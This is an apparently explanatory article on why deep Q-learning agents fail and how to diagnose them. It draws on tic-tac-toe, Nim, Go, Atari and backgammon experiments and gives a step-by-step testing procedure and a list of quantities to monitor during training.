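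The third row of the table shows bootstrapping past the end of the game. When X completes the top row, the target should be 1. If the program also subtracts a discounted value for the finished board, and the network gives that board a value of 0.8, the target falls to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the finished board's value exceeds 1.11, a win gets a lower target than a draw. The forum code could make this error too, because it treated the game as over only when the board was full.

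A table often hides this mistake. Nobody moves from a finished board, so its entries are never updated, and if they start at 0 they add nothing to the target. A network's outputs for a finished board change whenever the network trains on similar boards, and no training data corrects them. With the plus sign, the result can resemble the two-state example in which only s1 is updated, where each update raises the target as well as the estimate.

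Illegal moves cause the same kind of trouble. A tic-tac-toe network usually has nine outputs for every board, including those for occupied squares. The agent never plays on an occupied square, so the network's output for that move is never trained directly. In *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 2* (2025), a post on the blog Probably wrong, Alexander Kunkel trained a DQN to move second against an opponent that always opened in the top left corner. The network gave that corner a strongly negative value, which Kunkel traced to its random initial weights. In another DQN, trained against a random player, the outputs ranged from about −7 to 4, although every result in the game is worth between −1 and 1.

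Kunkel's program excluded illegal moves both when choosing a move and when training, so their values did no harm. But if a program excludes them only when choosing, the maximum in the target can still come from an illegal move. In the last row of the table, an occupied square has a value of 4 on every next board, so all of O's moves get the same target and the agent cannot learn to block. This adds to the overestimation that the maximum causes even among legal moves.

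### Positions that never came up in training

An agent can have correct targets and still play badly on boards it has rarely seen. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, but two players who never vary their moves pass through the same handful in every game. When Kunkel trained agents against an opponent that always made the same choice, the agents learned to draw reliably. On other boards, the network's values depended on how it generalised from those few.

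Self-play, in which an agent plays against itself or a copy, has the same weakness. As both sides improve, they stop making moves with low estimated values, so the positions that follow those moves no longer appear in the training data. A random opponent often makes those moves. An agent can therefore play well against strong opponents, whose moves resemble its own, but badly against a weak one.

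Random moves during training help only if they continue for long enough. In Kunkel's *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 4* (2025), ε falls from 1 to 0.1 within about 230 games, but the first update happens only after 1,000 transitions are stored. That takes at least 200 games, since a player makes at most five moves in each. So heavy exploration is almost over before the agent has learned anything. Replay preserves those early games, but an untrained network chose the agent's non-random moves in them. Once ε reaches 0.1, a board that requires two particular random moves by the agent comes up in fewer than 1% of games.

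The entries in Kunkel's table started at 0.6, which is better than a draw. This gave the agent another way to explore, because untried moves looked attractive until it had tested them. It is hard to do the same with a network, because updates for other boards soon change the values of the untried moves.

### Opponents that keep changing

When two agents learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment, each agent's environment keeps changing. A move that used to win may start losing once the opponent learns a reply. This violates the Markov property that Q-learning assumes. A replay memory worsens the problem because it holds replies that the opponent no longer makes.

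Kunkel tested this by training two copies of each kind of agent against each other for 10,000 games. The tabular agents swung between wins, losses and draws at first, then settled on drawing every game. The DQN agents kept switching between winning every test game, drawing every one and losing every one. Kunkel reports that this happened regardless of the settings or the network.

The changing opponent can't fully explain the losses, since the tabular agents faced one too. With a network, an update that improves the agent's response to the opponent's latest strategy can also change its moves in many other board positions. But these DQN agents had no target network, so the experiment doesn't show that every version of DQN would behave this way.

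The target with the minus sign avoids part of the problem because a stored transition then contains only the player's own move and the resulting board, which is the same whoever the opponent is. The network's current values account for the opponent's reply. Changing the opponent still affects which boards the agent sees, but it does not make the stored transitions wrong.

### DQN in tic-tac-toe and Othello

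Kunkel also compares how well the agents play, using minimax as a benchmark. Minimax searches every possible continuation and assumes that the opponent will reply perfectly. The table shows results for playing second, where a random player loses 58% of its games.

| Agent moving second | Result against random play |
|---|---|
| Minimax | wins about 80%, never loses |
| Tabular Q-learning | wins about 90%, loses occasionally |
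| DQN without a target network | loses about 10% |
| Improved DQN | loses about 3% |

The improved agent combined Double DQN, prioritised replay and a duelling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. It took about 25 minutes to train on a desktop computer, compared with 3 minutes for the simpler DQN. It still lost 5% of the games in which it moved first, even though moving first is easier. Adding only a target network brought no clear improvement.

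These agents play far better than random, but they still lose games that a perfect player would not lose. Not every loss is a sign of poor learning. An agent that learns to maximise its average result against a weak opponent may lose a few games in return for winning more. In *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 1* (2025), Kunkel explains that the tabular agent won more often than minimax because it took risks that usually succeed against a random player.

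Kunkel's comparison is informal. The tabular agent worked well with 30,000 to 50,000 training games, while the DQN usually had only 3,000, so part of the gap may come from the amount of training. The headline results also seem to come from single trained agents, so they are weak evidence of how agents trained with other seeds would perform.

A DQN can stop improving while it is still weak. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Othello*, Meghji, Agha and Rafique (2026) trained a DQN with replay and a target network against a random player. The DQN won 68.1% of its games against that player after 20,000 training games and 66.8% after 100,000.

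Meghji and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because their network reached its capacity, but the paper does not establish the cause. Another possible cause is the replay memory, which held only 10,000 transitions, or about 330 games at 30 moves each. The update rule is also a possible cause, because it has a plus sign that is correct only if the next state comes after the opponent's reply. The paper does not report results separately for the two seats, and its count of 200,000 test games in the last round of training does not match the 200 games in each round.

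### Blind spots in Nim

Because Nim has a known solution, researchers can check an agent's move in every position instead of only counting wins. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the best move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying. If the result is 0, the player whose turn it is will lose against correct play, so a winning move is one that makes the result 0.

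Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games* (published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), tested an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Instead of using Q-learning, the agent learned from the results of its own games and from a search guided by its network's proposed moves and estimates of who would win. Bootstrapping therefore could not have caused any failure.

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the agent came close to being a champion. Its network assigned 97.9% probability to the winning first move, which removes the whole heap of 9.

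If the opponent starts instead and takes two counters from the heap of 7, the agent faces heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses against perfect play, and the error remained after more than four million simulated continuations. A random opponent would create this position in one of every 25 games it starts, and would then choose the winning reply only one time in 15, so tests against a random player would rarely expose the error.

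The agent evaluated positions less accurately in games with more heaps. With five heaps, the network correctly identified the winning player in about 90% of positions. With six heaps this fell to just over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the seven-heap agent had improved against its own earlier versions before levelling off, so progress in self-play did not mean that it could tell who was winning.

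To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables and repeated the five-heap training. The tables chose the best move about twice as often as the network did, though they were no better at judging who was winning. In another test, the researchers gave each player separate heaps, which removes the need for binary addition. The network learned this version within ten rounds of training.

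Zhou and Riis conclude that the main obstacle is parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, rather than poor exploration. In Nim, changing one heap can reverse the result, so boards that look alike to a network often have opposite values. Their evidence is good for five heaps, but they tried the tables only at that size and tested one main type of network. Most games also depend much less on parity. More generally, a good record from the starting position can hide serious weaknesses in other positions. A stricter test is possible for games with a solver. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) checks its Connect Four agents against a solver that gives the result of every position and the number of moves needed to reach it.

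### Atari scores below random play

Trained agents can also do worse than random play in games without an opponent. The clearest example is the Atari game Skiing, where every score is negative and scores closer to 0 are better.

| Player | Skiing score |
|---|---|
| Random play | −17,098 |
| Human | −4,337 |
| Ape-X | −10,790 |
| R2D2 | −30,022 |
| MuZero | −29,968 |
| Dreamer | −29,965 |
| PPO | −29,926 |
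| Agent57, 1 billion frames | −25,261 |
| Agent57, 90 billion frames | −4,289 |
| R2D2 with adaptive settings | −3,851 |
| MEME, 200 million frames | −3,402 |

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports the scores for Ape-X, R2D2 and MuZero, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports those for PPO and Dreamer. R2D2 is a descendant of DQN, PPO trains its policy directly, and MuZero and Dreamer learn a model of the game. These four scored within 100 points of each other and far below random play, so the failure is not specific to Q-learning. Their similar scores suggest that they had all settled on the same bad behaviour.

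Skiing is hard partly because the game adds the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a penalty 500 steps away is discounted to 22% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 to less than 1%. This can explain why an agent ignores the gates, but not why it does so much worse than random play.

Later agents solved the problem. *Agent57* (2020) includes a version of R2D2 that adjusts its exploration and discount factor during training, and this version beat the human score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) shows that a score below random can be temporary. Agent57 was still well below random after a billion frames but slightly above the human score after 90 billion. MEME, the agent that paper introduces, passed the human score within 200 million frames.

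As in Skiing, a trained agent has scored below random play in Bowling. Ape-X, another descendant of DQN, scored 18.0, while random play scores 23.1 and R2D2 scored 219.5. An agent can therefore have a strong average over many games and still have learned nothing useful in some of them.

### How TD-Gammon succeeded

TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, also learned from self-play. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) reports that a network that saw only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level. With added hand-designed features, it came extremely close to the best human players.

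The program avoided several of the problems above. It estimated the value of positions instead of actions and chose moves by comparing the positions its legal moves led to, so it had no outputs for illegal moves. It also learned on-policy, which avoided the off-policy part of the deadly triad, and the dice kept producing positions that neither side would have chosen.

Pollack and Blair argue that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to the nature of backgammon and to an opponent that improved along with the learner. They trained a backgammon network of about 4,000 weights without TD learning, and it worked surprisingly well. They started with all weights at zero, repeatedly played the current network against a slightly altered copy, and adjusted the weights whenever the copy won.

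### How QZero learned Go

Go has no dice, and programs had mastered it only with the help of search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained an agent called QZero by Q-learning alone, starting from random weights and without human games. One network supplies the values for both players, and the target is

y = r − γ(1 − d) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) [ Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′|s′) ]

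The minus sign in front accounts for the change of player. The factor d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise, which prevents bootstrapping past the end. The sum covers only legal moves. The policy π gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), so moves with higher Q-values are more likely but others still occur. The last term rewards a varied policy, and the temperature τ, set to 0.081, controls how varied it is.

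This variety also lets self-play cover a wide range of positions. During training, QZero drew its moves from these probabilities and gave every move a small minimum chance. Liu and Wang remark that the games look highly random, yet the agent learned sophisticated play from them. The replay memory held 150 million moves by the end, and a slowly updated target network supplied the values.

Even with a correct target, the network failed to learn in each of the first three attempts. It kept giving every move the same value, while its loss stayed low. The likely cause is the sparse reward. In a game of 300 moves, only the last move's target includes a reward. The other 299 targets are computed from the network's own outputs, so a network that gives every move the same value can fit nearly all of them without learning anything about Go.

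Liu and Wang solved this with what they call ignition, a first stage in which the final result of the game is the target for every move. The network therefore doesn't bootstrap until it has learned something about winning and losing. All three attempts with ignition succeeded, and the three without it failed. If ignition made no difference and three of the six attempts were going to succeed anyway, this split would occur by chance one time in 20.

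The contribution of the other parts is less certain. Liu and Wang also call the varied policy and the target network essential, but they did not test training without them. They suspect that training without the reward for variety would still work, but less efficiently.

Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics processors. Playing people online without search, it reached 5 dan, a rank they estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 on the Elo scale of playing strength. AlphaGo's network without search is rated at about 2,200, AlphaGo Zero's at 3,055, and top professionals at 3,600 to 3,800. QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it.

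## Finding the fault in an agent that does not learn

It is hard to tell the cause of a low score from the score alone, because diverging estimates, a network that has lost plasticity, a replay memory without the right positions and a wrong sign in the target can all produce the same flat learning curve. The loss may not help either, since QZero's loss stayed low in the attempts where it learned nothing. Telling these faults apart requires tests in which only one of them can occur.

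### Replacing one source of error at a time

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where programmers test each part of a program separately. They chose eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including gridworlds and a simplified pendulum. They began with a version of fitted Q-iteration in which the network was the only source of error, then added the other sources back.

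| Version | Targets | Training data in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | computed from the known probabilities | every state and action |
| Sampled | computed from observed transitions | a new sample |
| Replay | computed from observed transitions | a sample from a memory of past transitions |

In the exact version, small networks ended far from Q∗, and also far from the best approximation of Q∗ they could represent. A likely reason is that the network has to fit every set of targets along the way, as in Boyan and Moore's square, where the final answer was a plane but the early targets were not. Larger networks did much better. Estimates grew to more than ten times the true values in only 0.9% of runs.

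Limited data did more harm. Agents with few samples overfitted, and too many gradient steps per sample made them learn quickly at first and then do worse. Replay reduced the overfitting. Training on the replay memory gave a lower error than training on new samples from the current policy, even when Fu and colleagues measured the error on the states that policy visited.

Changes in the targets mattered less than expected. Averaging each new target with the old estimate usually slowed learning without improving the result, except in the two smallest networks. Changes in the training data from one round to the next had little relation to the score.

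The choice of data mattered, but broad coverage was not reliably best. In the exact version, weightings that covered many states and actions worked best, such as uniform weighting or the average over all past policies. But with every source of error present, a small network reached only 19% of the optimal return with uniform weighting, compared with 45% when the data was weighted towards the current policy.

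### What later work revised

The finding on overfitting has changed most. Fu and colleagues thought that large networks overfit more but were still worth using. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* found that on a crawling task for a simulated humanoid, larger networks had lower TD error on both the training data and held-out transitions. The small networks overfit because their targets were poor.

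*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding about changing data. SAC got worse with more updates per step, even when it learned from a successful agent's recorded data in shuffled order. Neither poor exploration nor a drifting data distribution could fully explain the decline.

Fu and colleagues' result on changing targets is limited because they kept the targets fixed during each round of fitting. They never tested DQN without a target network, which did far worse in Vincent's experiments unless it had LayerNorm. Their short runs on small problems also provide little evidence about the slow loss of plasticity that later studies linked to changing targets.

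*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) showed that the data an agent collects may fail to correct its errors. Revisiting a state does not help if the target there is also wrong. The paper's method reweights the stored transitions, which substantially improved results on tasks such as learning from noisy rewards.

Fu and colleagues left overestimation and multi-step returns for later study. They found that divergence is rare. This fits van Hasselt's Atari runs only if divergence means unbounded growth, because soft divergence was common in those runs and, with plain Q-learning, more common in larger networks.

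### A step-by-step test on tic-tac-toe

The same method works on tic-tac-toe. Of the 5,478 reachable positions, 958 are finished games. The other 4,520 have 16,167 legal moves in total, so a table can hold the exact value of every move. The steps below assume one network for both players, the target with the minus sign, and γ = 0.9.

1. Solve the game exactly. Start with the fullest boards and work backwards. A move that ends the game is worth its reward, and any other move is worth −γ times the best value on the next board. All nine opening moves should come out at 0, because perfect play leads to a draw. Then put this table in the network's place and let the training program compute its target for each of the 16,167 moves. Every target should equal the value already in the table. If one does not, the program has a bug, most likely in its treatment of signs, finished games or illegal moves,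 and no amount of tuning will fix it.

2. Fit the network to the exact values by supervised learning. The targets are now correct and never move. If the network still cannot fit them, it may be too small, the learning rate may be unsuitable, or the input may leave out something about the board. It is the largest error that counts here, since a low average can hide a few terrible positions. A move that wins or loses under perfect play has a value of at least 0.9⁸ = 0.43 in size, so a network with every error below 0.2 will never prefer a losing move to a drawing one.

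3. Train a new network by Q-learning on positions and legal moves drawn uniformly from the full list. The network now supplies its own targets, but exploration and correlated data still play no part. First run the same code with a table and a learning rate of 1. Nothing in the game is random and it lasts at most nine moves, so the table must reach the exact values within nine sweeps. If the table succeeds and the network fails, the trouble lies in combining bootstrapping with shared weights. A larger network or a longer interval between target copies may then help.

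4. Let the agent gather its own data. If only this step fails, the suspects are exploration, the replay memory and the opponent. Check which of the 4,520 positions the memory contains, and compare the network's errors on those with its errors on the rest. Large errors only on missing positions point to exploration. Large errors on positions that the agent often sees point to the way it samples them, or to replies that the opponent no longer makes.

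Each step needs runs with several random seeds, because the same settings can succeed with one seed and fail with another. The blog post *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes settings that had trained an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square. When the blogger ran them three more times, only one of those runs succeeded.

An agent that passes all four steps may still fail at a larger game, but the basic code is then unlikely to be the cause. If a problem has no exact solution, the agent can be tested on a smaller version instead. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* are smaller still. The simplest has one state, one action and a reward of 1, and the test supplies the correct Q-value, which is also 1.

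### What to record during training

| Quantity | Compare it with | A mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Q-value, ignoring its sign | the greatest possible return (1 in tic-tac-toe, 100 for DQN on Atari) | soft divergence |
| Predicted return | the discounted return that the greedy policy then collects | overestimation, if the prediction is higher |
| TD error | the true error, where exact values exist | errors that cancel in the TD error |
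| Share of states whose best action changed | the share earlier in training | interference, or too high a learning rate |
| Score of the greedy policy, with ε = 0 | the training score, and random play from the same seat | a mistake that the agent repeats and random moves conceal |

Some of these checks need care in a two-player game. The Q-values are based on both sides playing well, so a correct network will predict lower returns than the agent collects against a random opponent. For a fair comparison, the greedy policy should play both sides. Many positions also have several equally good moves, and switching between them is harmless. When the exact table is available to identify these moves, it makes more sense to count only switches from a good move to a worse one.

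A rising loss is not always a bad sign. According to PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, value estimates usually start near 0, so the loss goes up when the agent first finds rewards. If all the values look plausible but new data hardly change them, it is worth checking the network for dormant units.

The comparison with random play is easy to skip. In a post on its version of DQN, OpenAI (2017) showed random actions in the Atari game H.E.R.O. that a viewer could easily mistake for early learning.

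### Why a small TD error proves little

The TD error is the easiest of these quantities to record, because training already computes it. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed how badly it can mislead. They studied the Bellman error, which is the average TD error for a state and action, when estimating the values of a fixed policy. If Δ is the error in an estimate and Δ′ the error in the estimate for the next state, then

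Bellman error = Δ − γ × average of Δ′

Value errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, estimates that are all 1 too high have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. Estimates that are all 100 too high also have a Bellman error of 1. So an average Bellman error of 1 on the policy's own data can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

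In tic-tac-toe, the minus sign changes which errors cancel. If a network overrates X by 0.5 in every position, its values are 0.5 too high when X is to move and 0.5 too low when O is. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is only 0.05 for any move that does not end the game. For moves that end the game, the TD error is the full 0.5 because their targets contain no estimate, but averaging over all moves can hide these larger errors.

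When data are missing, the TD error can be zero even though the value estimates are wrong. Suppose there are two states and no rewards, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the estimated values are 99 and 100, the TD error at γ = 0.99 is exactly 0, although both true values are 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both effects in simulated robots. They compared the residual-gradient method, which minimises the Bellman error directly, with fitted Q-evaluation, which fits the network to frozen targets. The table gives their results for a humanoid, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

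| Noise in the data-collecting policy | Residual gradient: Bellman error | Residual gradient: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, one method's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than the other's, but its values were six times less accurate. Nothing in these simulations was random, so the double-sampling problem cannot have caused this.

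The TD error still has some use. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between the Bellman error and the value error for one algorithm on the policy's own data. Li and colleagues used TD error on held-out transitions to choose among four settings for the number of updates per step in SAC. On a swimming task, the chosen setting had an average rank of 1.36 out of 4, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for three other measures, including the training TD error. Across seven tasks the advantage was small, at 1.61 against 1.70 to 1.82. It seems reasonable to use held-out TD error to compare settings of one agent, but unwise to use it to compare different algorithms or to conclude that the values are correct.

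### Bugs that raise no error

Many faults are unrelated to the theory of Q-learning. OpenAI found that six of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms had subtle bugs, which community members had discovered and the programmers had confirmed. One of the six reported scores higher than the true ones. OpenAI's own DQN played Seaquest poorly because a mistake in converting the screen to greyscale made the fish disappear. Looking at the network's actual input revealed the problem immediately.

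Another bug came from an ambiguous sentence in the 2015 DQN paper about clipping the error. The clipping is meant to give the Huber loss, but one implementation clipped the error inside the loss function. This makes the gradient zero whenever the error exceeds 1, so the agent learns nothing from its largest errors. OpenAI recommends fixing bugs before tuning, since otherwise the tuning may only compensate for an undiscovered bug. It found most of the bugs in its post by rereading the code several times.

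The main difficulty in finding a fault is the time it takes. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes losing a couple of months to a fault in the normalisation of rewards and pixels. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing it. When a run takes ten hours, trying the first idea that comes to mind wastes days, so the post recommends spending longer thinking about possible explanations and keeping a detailed log.

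Using an established library does not rule out the implementation as the cause. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues trained five versions of DQN with the same hyperparameters on three Atari games. Most did worse than the version in Google's Dopamine library or varied more between runs. One library began lowering ε immediately, while Dopamine waited. The two also filled in missing frames differently at the network's input. Hundal and colleagues then repeated a published comparison using a different implementation of DDPG, and two of its three outcomes reversed.

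Faults can also arise between the environment and the learning program. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) altered observations, actions, rewards and episode ends while PPO trained on four simulated control tasks. When they altered up to 10% of the values, checking whether the score had risen enough caught at most one run in ten. Recording every step on both sides and comparing the records caught every such fault on the three tasks where they tried it. This added about 3% to the training time on one of those tasks.

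Most of the undetected faults barely harmed the final policy, but Gou and Lu caution that this may not hold with replay memories or sparse rewards. Their list of real cases includes a library version that dropped rewards earned during the opponent's move. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that treats the opponent as part of the environment would then never learn that it had lost. Checking transitions from the replay memory against the rules of the game is a simple safeguard.

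Software can do some of this checking. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a tool that compares a program's Q-learning targets with the correct formula and looks for common faults in the network's weights, gradients and activations.

### When to use another method

Replacing the network with a table is the better choice when the table fits in memory and the agent can visit every entry many times, as in tic-tac-toe. A table keeps the convergence guarantee, and anyone can inspect a wrong value directly.

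If the rules are known, search may make learning unnecessary. Minimax plays tic-tac-toe perfectly without any training. In larger games, search can correct some of a network's mistakes by looking ahead, but the Nim experiments showed that it can also fail when the network directs it away from the winning move. Search needs a model of the environment and computing time before each move.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO suit problems where a fast simulator can generate new data quickly. They can handle continuous actions without maximising over all of them, and they can learn to randomise, which matters in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. They also need less memory. Hundal and colleagues could run eight PPO trials at once on their servers but only two of DQN, because of its replay memory.

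Switching to PPO does not remove the need for testing. Hundal and colleagues ran five PPO implementations on 56 games. Three beat human scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. PPO also discards its data after a few updates, which is a drawback on a real robot, where data is hard to collect, and rules out learning from old records. Q-learning with a network is most useful when experience is hard to collect or already recorded, and the problem is too large for a table.
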